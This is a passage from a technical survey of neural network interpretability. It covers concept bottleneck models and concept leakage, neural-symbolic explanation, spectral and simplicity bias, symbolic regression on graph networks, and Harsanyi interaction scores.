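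Both methods examine only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations in image networks. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each. They made this affordable with a quick estimate that rules out most candidates, reducing the average number of formulas to check from 39,656 to 129. Many neurons got what the researchers call default labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returns for untrained networks:

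| Activation range | Average IoU | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas with the highest overlap are therefore the least informative about what the network has learned, so IoU alone is a poor measure of an explanation. Across all five ranges, about 85% of neurons responded to things unrelated to each other. One responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues caution that these judgements are subjective.

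Compositional explanations assume that a single neuron is the right thing to explain and that the labels include the concepts it responds to. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that seemed to detect vertical rails, but the data had no label for these, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by using another model to mark concepts in the images, so users can add their own concepts. The formulas then depend on how well that model recognises the concepts.

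### Concept bottleneck models

A network may not have the concepts people want, but researchers can train it to have them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this older idea on modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One model used ten findings, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Another used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of bird.

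They trained the models in three ways. In an independent model, the second part learns from the true concepts. In a sequential model, it learns from the first part's predictions. A joint model trains both parts together to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The standard network in the table learned only the answers, and Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers, as TCAV does, to read the attributes from its activations:

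| Model | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by a few percentage points. The linear classifiers made about three times as many mistakes (last column), which is evidence against assuming that a network will develop people's concepts by itself. Even with an accurate classifier, a user would not know how to change one concept in the network without affecting others.

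In a bottleneck model, a radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can simply replace the predicted value, and the second part recalculates the grade. Replacing two findings with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were replaced, the independent model did best, because its second part had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ at 0.01, corrections made the grades slightly worse, because the second part was using the concept values in some way that did not match their names.

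### Concept leakage

Concept leakage means that a concept's score carries information that its name does not. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with an extreme case. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then predicted from these two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network's accuracy should have been no better than 50%, but it reached 69%.

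This works because the scores are continuous. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so when scoring how likely each digit is to be a 4, the first network might give the 9 a score of 0.05 and the 0 a score of 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the second network can use the difference to distinguish the 9 from the 0. The first network had finished training before the second began, so leakage can occur even when the two are not trained together.

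Joint training can make leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent statements were true, but the model had only two of them as concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how often a random "yes" case scored above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. With the true values of the two concepts, the best possible result is 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third statement. Giving the model an extra unit for the missing concept did not prevent leakage. In a separate experiment, making the concept scores uncorrelated did not prevent it either.

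Leakage makes the second part's reasoning misleading. A user who saw that "is a 4" helped to predict odd numbers would look for a connection between the two that the data does not contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that leakage is hard to notice because it does not harm performance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore proposes scores based on information theory. One compares how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the answer:

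leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true one and y the answer. The quantity I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer.

A low leakage score is not enough to show that an explanation is good. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so the concepts have little opportunity to leak.

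### A rule for each input

Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes most leakage but usually lowers accuracy. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept as a vector. This makes them more accurate, but the second part of the model works with vectors that people can't read.

The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues presented in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), uses the vectors only to write a rule. For each input, small neural networks decide which concepts are relevant and whether to negate them. The system then applies the resulting rule to the concepts' truth values. For one X-ray, it might write

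severe ← bone_spur ∧ narrow_joint

If "and" takes the lower of two truth values, then values of 0.9 and 0.8 give "severe" a value of 0.8. The whole calculation is smooth enough for gradient descent, so the system can learn to write rules from examples of correct answers.

Barbiero and colleagues report that their system was up to 25% more accurate than earlier interpretable concept models. On tasks where they knew the correct rules, it found matching rules even when trained without concept labels.

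The system calculates its answer from the rule, but its choice of rule is still opaque, and information can leak through that choice. For two patients with bone spurs, the system could write "severe ← bone_spur" for one and "severe ← ¬bone_spur" for the other. Each answer would follow correctly from its rule, but the choice of rule would determine the answer. Finding such a contradiction would require comparing the rules for many inputs.

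### How well concepts match networks

The most thorough recent test, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), compared six kinds of bottleneck model trained with concept labels. One of its datasets, PartImageNet, has only 40 concepts for 158 classes of object, and even a model given the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy. Models with rounded concepts reached 9 to 10%. Models with continuous scores or vectors reached 71 to 75%, close to the 77% of a standard network, and predicted the concepts with 98 to 99% accuracy. Most of their success in classifying objects must therefore have come from information that the concept names do not express.

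Alshami and colleagues also examined which parts of the image the concept predictions depended on. In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* had used post-hoc methods to argue that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Alshami and colleagues found that with GradCAM, a saliency method that passed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks, only 26 to 40% of the positive attribution for bird concepts fell on the relevant part of the bird. For the small parts in the Pascal-Part dataset, the figure was 6 to 7%. Guided GradCAM gave 53 to 68% for birds, but it failed those checks.

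A test that doesn't rely on saliency maps supports the same conclusion. When artificial pictures showed birds with one attribute swapped for another, the models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. They had probably memorised a list of attributes for each species. The training data makes this more likely, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A model can then predict "black wings" by recognising a crow, without using the wings.

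Methods that don't use human labels have a similar problem. Some use a language model to list useful concepts and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that CLIP's scores may not reflect what an individual image shows.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating all leakage, because real datasets nearly always lack some of the concepts needed for accurate predictions and a model has to get the missing information somewhere else. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies this information while keeping each named concept in a separate part of the representation, where users can correct it. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values.

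In the main experiment, a bird identification model had 22 named concepts and 500 extra units with no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the concepts, and predicted the concepts almost as well. Correcting concepts by hand improved its answers too. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two concept-only models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

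These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents users from correcting a model. They are weaker evidence that the concepts explain the model's answers, because 500 smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful. They may well be useful to a birdwatcher who wants to correct a mistake, but they do not fully explain why the model identified a particular bird, because the 22 concepts leave out whatever raised its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

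## Where neural-symbolic work and explainable AI diverge

Neural-symbolic integration and explainable AI share many methods. Stan and colleagues class concept bottleneck models and neural decision trees as neural-symbolic hybrids, although researchers in explainable AI use both. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* treats neural-symbolic systems as one approach to explainable AI, next to readable models that approximate a black box. The fields differ mainly in what their researchers set out to explain, where they get their vocabulary and what they accept as evidence:

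| | Neural-symbolic integration | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the explanation | Usually a model built to use readable symbols; in rule extraction, a finished network's behaviour | Usually a finished network's behaviour, often for one decision |
| Source of the vocabulary | An expert or an existing knowledge base | The parts of the input, such as pixels or words; in concept methods, the user |
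| When explanation enters | Before training, during training or while the system runs; in rule extraction, after training | Usually after training |
| Form | Rules, proofs and programs, sometimes with variables | Scores, heat maps and small local models |
| Usual tests | Accuracy on the task, obedience to the rules, fidelity | Fidelity, sanity checks, sometimes studies with users |
| Scale | Rich logic on small tasks, simpler rules for one layer of a larger network | Any model that researchers can query, though exact scores can take very long to compute |

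The toy medical rule applies to every patient because it uses a variable, while SHAP's scores for Ana apply only to her and do not show how her two risk factors combine.

Rules with variables are also the hardest to use at scale. Michel--Délétie and Sarker note that many neural-symbolic methods use only simple true-or-false statements because first-order logic allows far more possible formulas. The networks in these systems also often need training data with labels for the intermediate symbols, and such data is scarce.

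Some neural-symbolic systems use very large networks and leave the logic to separate software. Sawant and Krejčí describe Logic-LM, which, like SatLM, pairs a language model with a solver. If Logic-LM's language model translates a problem into malformed logic, it receives the solver's error message and tries again. Sawant and Krejčí think this approach gives up some interpretability in return for stronger guarantees that the reasoning is correct.

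Neither kind of work in the table usually studies the algorithm a network runs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out that algorithm from the network's activations and weights. Sawant and Krejčí report that most of its detailed results concern small models or narrow tasks.

### What the reviews counted

Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, that combine symbols with deep learning for the sake of explanation. Of these, 79 extract symbols from trained networks, 71 inject symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 describe hybrids that use symbols as they run. Grouping their yearly figures shows how the balance changed:

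| Period | Extraction | Injection | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| 2020–2022 | 37 | 18 | 46 |
| 2023–June 2025 | 35 | 42 | 69 |

Stan and colleagues see a shift from explaining black boxes to building models that are explainable by design. The last period covers only two and a half years, so the counts are compared per year. Extraction studies rose slightly, from about 12 to 14 a year, while injection studies grew much faster, from 6 to about 17. Hybrids went from about 15 to 28.

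These figures describe the overlap between the two fields. The search required symbols, neural networks and explanation together, so it left out most work on feature attribution. It also covered only leading journals and conferences, apart from some papers that experts suggested.

Michel--Delétie and Sarker looked at a shorter period, 2021 and 2022. Among more than 10,000 papers from leading conferences, they found 54 that used neural-symbolic methods to make AI more trustworthy. All but two were about interpretability. Leaving aside 16 papers on learning rules, they classified 24 methods as interpretable by design and 8 as post-hoc, with 2 unclear. Nearly all the interpretable-by-design methods worked only with a particular kind of model, while nearly all the post-hoc methods worked with any model. None of the 54 papers came from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.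 FAccT is small, but its absence suggests that the research communities had little contact.

Both reviews found weaknesses in how researchers test explanations. Michel--Delétie and Sarker write that researchers rarely check whether an explanation matches how the system decides, and they cite only five papers with user studies. Stan and colleagues also found few studies with people. Explainable AI is not clearly better at this. Futia and Vetrò (2020), in *On the Integration of Knowledge Graphs into Deep Learning Models*, cite earlier reviews that found the field paid too little attention to its intended users.

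Stan and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 3,800 participants, in which people who could see how a model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, probably because they had too much information. A readable model therefore does not guarantee that its users will make better decisions, even if everything they read about it is true.

### Which parts of a neural-symbolic system people can read

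Michel--Delétie and Sarker warn that neural-symbolic systems are not always interpretable. They reviewed only papers whose systems used their symbols, and excluded systems that merely displayed a graph as an explanation. To make a system interpretable, they advise giving its symbols a strong role, especially in the steps that lead to the final output.

Suppose a hospital has a set of medical rules. In one system, a network reads a scan and outputs "fracture", and a rule then determines whether to refer the patient. Another system converts the rules into vectors and feeds them to a network along with the scan, and the network makes the decision. Both are neural-symbolic, but only the first has a readable last step. Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, similarly argues that knowledge injected as vectors or as an extra term in the training error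 loses its structure, so it does little to explain the result.

Stan and colleagues observe another limitation of rules in the training objective, which can certify that a model complies with a constraint but do not reveal its internal mechanism. For example, a bank might train a loan model never to lower an applicant's score when income rises. Many models satisfy this rule, so the rule does not explain why one applicant received a particular score.

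Even when the symbols determine the answer, a person can follow the reasoning only after a network has produced them, and a reasoning shortcut can give them the wrong meanings. Stan and colleagues consider matching concepts to a network's representations "often the bottleneck". They found that successful systems usually use a small set of concepts relevant to the task.

### Does an explanation need reasoning?

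Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, argued that most explainable AI gives people the material for an explanation but leaves them to construct it. They searched ten years of conference proceedings for words such as "explain". Cognitive scientists used these words much more often than researchers in machine learning, who sometimes meant how a system works and sometimes how it got from one input to one output. Doran and colleagues then defined three kinds of system:

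- An opaque system hides how it gets from input to output.
- An interpretable system lets users study the mathematics, such as the weights in a regression.
- A comprehensible system outputs symbols along with its answer, and users work out how these relate to the input and the answer.

A system can be comprehensible without being interpretable. Doran and colleagues compare this to a doctor who tells a patient what the tests indicate but explains the technical reasoning to a colleague.

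Suppose a network labels a photograph "factory" and also outputs the symbols "machine", "worker" and "conveyor belt". One user may conclude that the machines were decisive, and another that the conveyor belt was. Doran and colleagues thought it was dangerous to leave this step to users, because people with different background knowledge would arrive at different explanations. A "truly explainable" system would do the reasoning itself, using a knowledge base to connect the symbols to the label. The knowledge base might state, for example, that factories contain machines and conveyor belts. They hoped that neural-symbolic integration would help build such systems.

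Such a derivation gives every user the same explanation, and anyone can check its steps. But it shows only that the label fits the symbols. The derivation would be the same if the network had recognised the factory by its lighting. Wagner later used an example from Doran and colleagues as a benchmark and reported that a system based on Logic Tensor Networks passed it. This is evidence that such systems can be built. Testing whether the network relies on conveyor belts would require changing its internal representation of them and seeing whether the label changed.

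Sawant and Krejčí caution that extracted rules often only approximate the boundary between a network's answers. They separate the question of whether a compact program can summarise what a network does from the question of what algorithm the network itself runs. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

A summary is enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers to familiar inputs. It can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the surrogate for the clinic's network did with confidence scores. Reasoning further with the surrogate's rules would not reveal the failure.

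### The gaps Wagner found

Wagner's taxonomy of explanation methods covers, among other things, when each method is applied, what form its explanations take and how far it uses a network's internals. It has no column for the quality of the explanations, because most methods came without a comparable measure of it. Wagner identified four gaps:

- Current methods can reveal a fault but give users no way to correct it. Neural-symbolic researchers traditionally worked on putting knowledge into networks as well as getting it out.
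- Methods designed for any model cannot take advantage of a network's inductive biases, and many only imitate the relation between inputs and outputs.
- Very few methods examine what a network represents internally. TCAV is one of them.
- Methods should also describe a network's operations, meaning the steps by which it uses its representations to reach a decision.

Mileo proposes a cycle to close the first of these gaps. Researchers would extract knowledge from a trained network, check it against what experts know, explain it to them, and inject the corrected version into a new network before training. The cycle is still an untested plan, and Mileo notes that existing extraction methods mostly cover particular layers.

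The gap in inductive bias is clearest in a convolutional layer, which uses the same weights at every position. Someone who looks inside the network can describe a filter once and say that it applies everywhere. A method that can only query the network has to test different positions, and it cannot be sure that the untested ones behave the same way.

Wagner argues that an explanation has to cover both representation and operation. TCAV can show that a network's answer is sensitive to stripes, but not which steps produce that sensitivity. A soft decision tree gives a sequence of steps, but they are the tree's steps rather than the network's, and they work on raw pixels.

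### From the gaps to the network's own parts

These gaps support an argument that goes further than Wagner did:

1. Anyone who wants to correct a network, or to rely on it with unfamiliar inputs, needs an explanation of its computation.
2. Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently, so querying inputs and outputs cannot provide such an explanation.
3. The explanation must therefore rest on evidence from inside the network, both about what it represents and about what it does with those representations.
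4. Concepts that people choose in advance often do not match what is inside. Reasoning shortcuts, concept leakage and layers that resist rules are all signs of this.
5. A network's architecture and training favour some solutions over others, so its internal parts are not arbitrary and researchers can hope to discover them.
6. An explanation should therefore take its parts from what the network has learned, and people should look for names for them afterwards.

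The first premise holds only for some purposes. A loan applicant can find out whether a higher income would change the decision by querying the model. The second premise has good support, since He and colleagues proved it for particular pairs of networks, and the clinic's network and its surrogate provide a simple example.

The fourth premise is true of many networks, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion. Researchers can also respond to a mismatch by training the network to use the chosen concepts, as in concept bottleneck models, although leakage shows that this often works only partly. Wagner also kept to human concepts, finding directions for them inside the network and using them in logical formulas. The argument is therefore most convincing for existing networks that nobody can retrain.

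The fifth premise matters most. Futia and Vetrò point out that training on the same data can produce several accurate models whose internal paths are similar but not identical, so explanations can change from one model to the next. A part that researchers have identified in one network will help them understand others if these differences are small, but they will have to start again with every network if the differences are large.

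### Users have their own vocabulary

Futia and Vetrò would object that most people who need explanations cannot use parts taken from a network. They complain that explainable AI already produces methods that only deep learning experts can use. They want symbols to serve as a "lingua franca" between people and networks, and propose matching a network's inputs, internal units and outputs to a knowledge graph, a large collection of named things and the relations between them. Specialists in fields such as biology, finance and law have already worked out the concepts, so a doctor could receive an explanation in medical terms and ask further questions by querying the graph.

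Other papers support the view that an explanation depends on its audience. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) argues that people's understanding of a system depends partly on their background knowledge. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) defines an explainable AI as one that makes its functioning clear to a given audience. By this standard, a list of vectors does not explain anything to a radiologist.

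This is a good reason to translate a network's parts into familiar words, but the translation can be wrong. Suppose a unit responds to both wheels and round windows. If researchers match it to "wheel" in a knowledge graph, users will understand the explanation but be misled whenever the picture shows a building with round windows. The label "wheel or round window" is clumsier but more accurate. To find that label, researchers have to study what the unit responds to without assuming that the graph already contains the right concept. Futia and Vetrò's proposal therefore also depends on evidence from inside the network.

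Stan and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because researchers want symbols to explain the network but first need to know which symbols to use. Some parts of the network may have no short description, so an explanation for users would have to leave something out. Doran and colleagues consider this acceptable in some cases. For example, a doctor may simplify a diagnosis and build on a patient's own, partly inaccurate, ideas. Someone checking a network for faults cannot accept such omissions so easily, because the fault may lie in the part the explanation leaves out.

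### Why not use a readable model instead?

Rudin objects to explaining black boxes at all. She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would equal the model, and people could use it instead. An explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users cannot tell which. They also have two models to check instead of one when something goes wrong.

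Rudin's examples show that readable models also have practical advantages. If people mistype 1% of the roughly 130 factors that COMPAS needs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also thinks many judges may not know that the score ignores how serious the current crime is. With a transparent model, they could see which factors the score uses.

Readable models can lead to better predictions. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which helped them correct the data and discover false assumptions about where it came from.

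Rudin's case is strong for data of this kind, where each column has a clear meaning. The clinic's network is another example, because once someone has discovered its counting rule, the clinic can use that rule and discard the network.

Her argument that explanations must be wrong is less convincing for large networks that do many things. It assumes that an explanation is a second model meant to reproduce all of the first model's answers. If researchers worked out exactly how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, their explanation could be completely correct without replacing the model, which also translates and writes programs.

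Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that required a complete black box, based on her experience in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and energy. Even in these areas, a readable model that works from images usually needs a neural network to recognise what is in them. A bottleneck model for arthritis, for example, has a readable list of findings, but a network decides whether the X-ray shows a bone spur. Making the rest of the model readable leaves less to decode, but someone who doubts the finding still has to find out what that network has learned to detect.

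## What networks tend to learn, and explanations built on it

An explanation follows a network's inductive biases if it uses the kinds of parts that the architecture and training favour, combines them the way the network does, and treats something as simple when the network learns it easily.

Earlier methods often failed to meet one of these requirements. For example, the nodes of Wagner's soft decision trees were the wrong parts for photographs. M-of-N rules combine conditions much as a unit does, but under Odense and d'Avila Garcez's measure of complexity, "at least 5 of 13" is far more complex than "at least 1 of 13", even though a single unit can compute either with 13 equal weights and one constant.

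### Low frequencies first

A function has a high frequency if its output rises and falls rapidly as the input changes. Rahaman and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks on target functions made of ten frequencies. The networks fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the highest had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Small changes to the weights also disturbed the high frequencies more than the low ones, which suggests that many weights must be finely tuned together to produce high frequencies.

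*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) states this spectral bias formally. It writes the remaining error after t training steps as a sum of waves:

f_t − f* = Σᵢ αᵢ(t) φᵢ

Here f* is the function that fits the training data best, φᵢ is a wave of frequency i, and αᵢ is how much of that wave is still wrong. Spectral bias means that αᵢ shrinks faster for lower frequencies. For very wide, shallow networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that learning frequency k takes time proportional to k², so frequency 10 takes 25 times as long as frequency 2. These networks cannot learn odd frequencies if their units have no constant term.

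*Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) offers an intuitive reason why networks learn low frequencies, or broad patterns, first. Gradient descent first makes the changes that reduce the error most, and broad patterns usually account for most of the error. This can't be the whole reason, because Rahaman's networks learned the low frequencies first even when those frequencies accounted for the least error.

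*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the bias in realistic image networks too, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes that improved accuracy tended to raise the learned function's overall frequency but lower its frequency near the examples of each class. A good network is therefore smooth in some regions and not in others, so a smooth explanation may work near typical images but fail between classes.

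### Simple functions and simple cues

Researchers have also studied which functions a network computes when its weights are random. For example, a unit with two true-or-false inputs might switch on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and b is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Of the 36 possible settings, 12 produce a unit that is always on and 12 produce one that is always off. The other 12 each produce a different function, including AND and OR. No setting produces "either but not both". Settings picked at random will therefore produce one of the two simplest functions about two-thirds of the time.

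Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that large networks behave similarly. They draw on a result from information theory that limits the probability of getting a function f from random weights:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − c)

K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and c are constants. With a = 1, making the description ten bits longer lowers the limit by a factor of 1,024. The theory shows what form any bias would take, but does not prove that a network is biased. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the preference for simple functions as present even before training.

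Simplicity bias can be harmful. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which any one of several features was enough to determine the label. A single cutoff on one feature separated the two classes, while on the others the classes alternated in five bands. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, the networks' score fell to 0.5, which is chance, but it stayed at a perfect 1.0 when they scrambled all the complex features instead. The networks had ignored every feature but the simplest, and increasing the number of complex features did not change this. A network that has learned to recognise wolves by snow can fail in the same way on a wolf standing on grass, even though every training picture also showed the animal's shape.

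The bias helps someone trying to explain such a network, since the simplest sufficient cue is a good first guess. But in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such evidence came from partly artificial data, because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias rigorously, though only for networks with one hidden layer.

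*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) shows that the solution a network favours depends on the amount of training data. The paper treats learning as compression, where the favoured rule is the one that minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given that rule. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example, while a more accurate rule takes 600 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total up to 1,250 examples, and the accurate rule needs fewer after that. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. An explanation that is right for a network trained on a small dataset may therefore be wrong for the same architecture trained on a larger one.

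The bias also varies with the network's design. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that deep transformers, the architecture behind most language models, typically learn effects that involve few inputs before those that involve many. Parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1, is a hard case for this tendency because no smaller group of those bits gives any hint of the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research in which transformers' simplicity bias was so extreme that they failed to learn some specially constructed noisy datasets. It also mentions networks whose special activation functions make them favour complex solutions.

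### Forces in a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose an architecture whose biases suit physics and then looked for formulas inside it. Their graph network predicts how particles accelerate. It uses two small networks, φ and ψ:

message from particle j to particle i: eᵢⱼ = φ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

acceleration of particle i: aᵢ = ψ(vᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

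Here vᵢ lists a particle's properties, such as its position and mass. In Newton's mechanics, one likewise computes a force for each pair of particles, adds the forces on each particle, and divides by its mass. But training compares only the predicted accelerations with the correct ones, so the network is never given example forces.

The messages can be forced to resemble forces by making them small. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. With one neighbour, ψ must turn that neighbour's message into its force. With two, it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces, so

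ψ(e₁ + e₂) = ψ(e₁) + ψ(e₂)

This makes ψ linear in the messages. If a message also has exactly as many numbers as a force, and ψ loses no information, then ψ is invertible, so each message is a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotation. With 100 numbers per message, this no longer follows, because many different messages can lead to the same force.

Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions. The standard network had 100 message channels. The bottleneck network had two or three, one for each dimension of space. The other two had many channels but a penalty on using them: L1 penalised large messages, and KL added noise and penalised channels that carried information. The first three rows of the table show how well the true forces predict the main message channels in two dimensions, with 1 for a perfect match:

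| | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match for springs | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Match for a 1/r² force | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Match for electric charges | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Prediction error for springs | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Force laws recovered, out of 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The standard and bottleneck networks predicted springs equally well, yet only the bottleneck network had messages that anyone could read as forces.

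To recover the laws in the last row, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The program starts with random formulas, alters and recombines the better ones, and keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. The researchers then choose the formula at which the error drops most sharply for the complexity added. For a 1/r force, increasing the complexity score from 14 to 16 cut the error from 2.48 to 0.47, while going on to 22 only brought it to 0.38. The formula at 16 was

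message = (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r²

where m₂ is the sender's mass, Δx and Δy are the distances along each axis, and r is the total distance. This is the correct form, since Δx/r² and Δy/r² are the two components of a force that falls off as 1/r.

The network makes the search feasible by splitting the problem. If φ and ψ each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ pairs, while fitting them separately means considering two billion formulas. Symbolic regression applied directly to the particle data produced meaningless equations.

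The formula does not contain the receiver's mass, m₁, although the force does. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), which repeats the experiment, explains why. The network can either compute forces and divide by m₁ at the end, or compute each neighbour's contribution to the acceleration from the start. Both methods give the same predictions, but for a gravity-like force m₁ cancels in the second. Calling the messages "forces" is therefore slightly wrong here, and only examining the network's internal values shows this.

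Tan and colleagues also tried removing the least active channels during training. All eight messages they examined, two for each of four forces, then had the correct form, apart from small errors such as an extra constant. Half of the messages in their standard networks also had the correct form, whereas standard networks had yielded none of the laws in 2020. Readable parts can evidently form without a bottleneck, though less reliably.

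### A formula for dark matter

The force laws were known in advance, so Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. They trained an L1 network on a simulation with 215,854 halos. Only one of its 100 message channels carried any information, and symbolic regression gave

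density excess = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the C's are constants. Heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less. After the researchers refitted the constants to the data, the average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a conventional formula they had designed by hand.

They then repeated the training without the densest 20% of halos and obtained a formula of the same form:

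| | Error on training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

This is a good result for physics, because the formula stays accurate where the network fails. But as an explanation of the network, the formula has the same weakness as the MofN rules, because it leaves out whatever causes the network's large errors on dense halos.

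Later researchers have kept the basic method. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) uses the pairwise structure to keep the search small however many neighbours a point has. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) applies the method to molecules and materials. When a formula is not accurate enough, the paper adds a linear correction for what the formula misses, which at least makes the unexplained part visible.

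### Scoring combinations of inputs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works with networks that nobody designed to be readable. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, break a network's output into contributions from sets of inputs, using a formula that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in game theory:

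I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(T)

T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself. To find u(T), one replaces every input outside T with a baseline value and measures how far the output is from its value when all inputs are at the baseline. For two inputs, the formula reduces to

I(x) = u(x), I(y) = u(y), I(x, y) = u(x, y) − u(x) − u(y)

The last quantity is what the two inputs contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. It separates the three functions to which SHAP gave identical scores:

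| Function | I(x) | I(y) | I(x, y) | Shapley value of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + ½ = ½ |
| (x + y) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ + 0 = ½ |
| x OR y | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − ½ = ½ |

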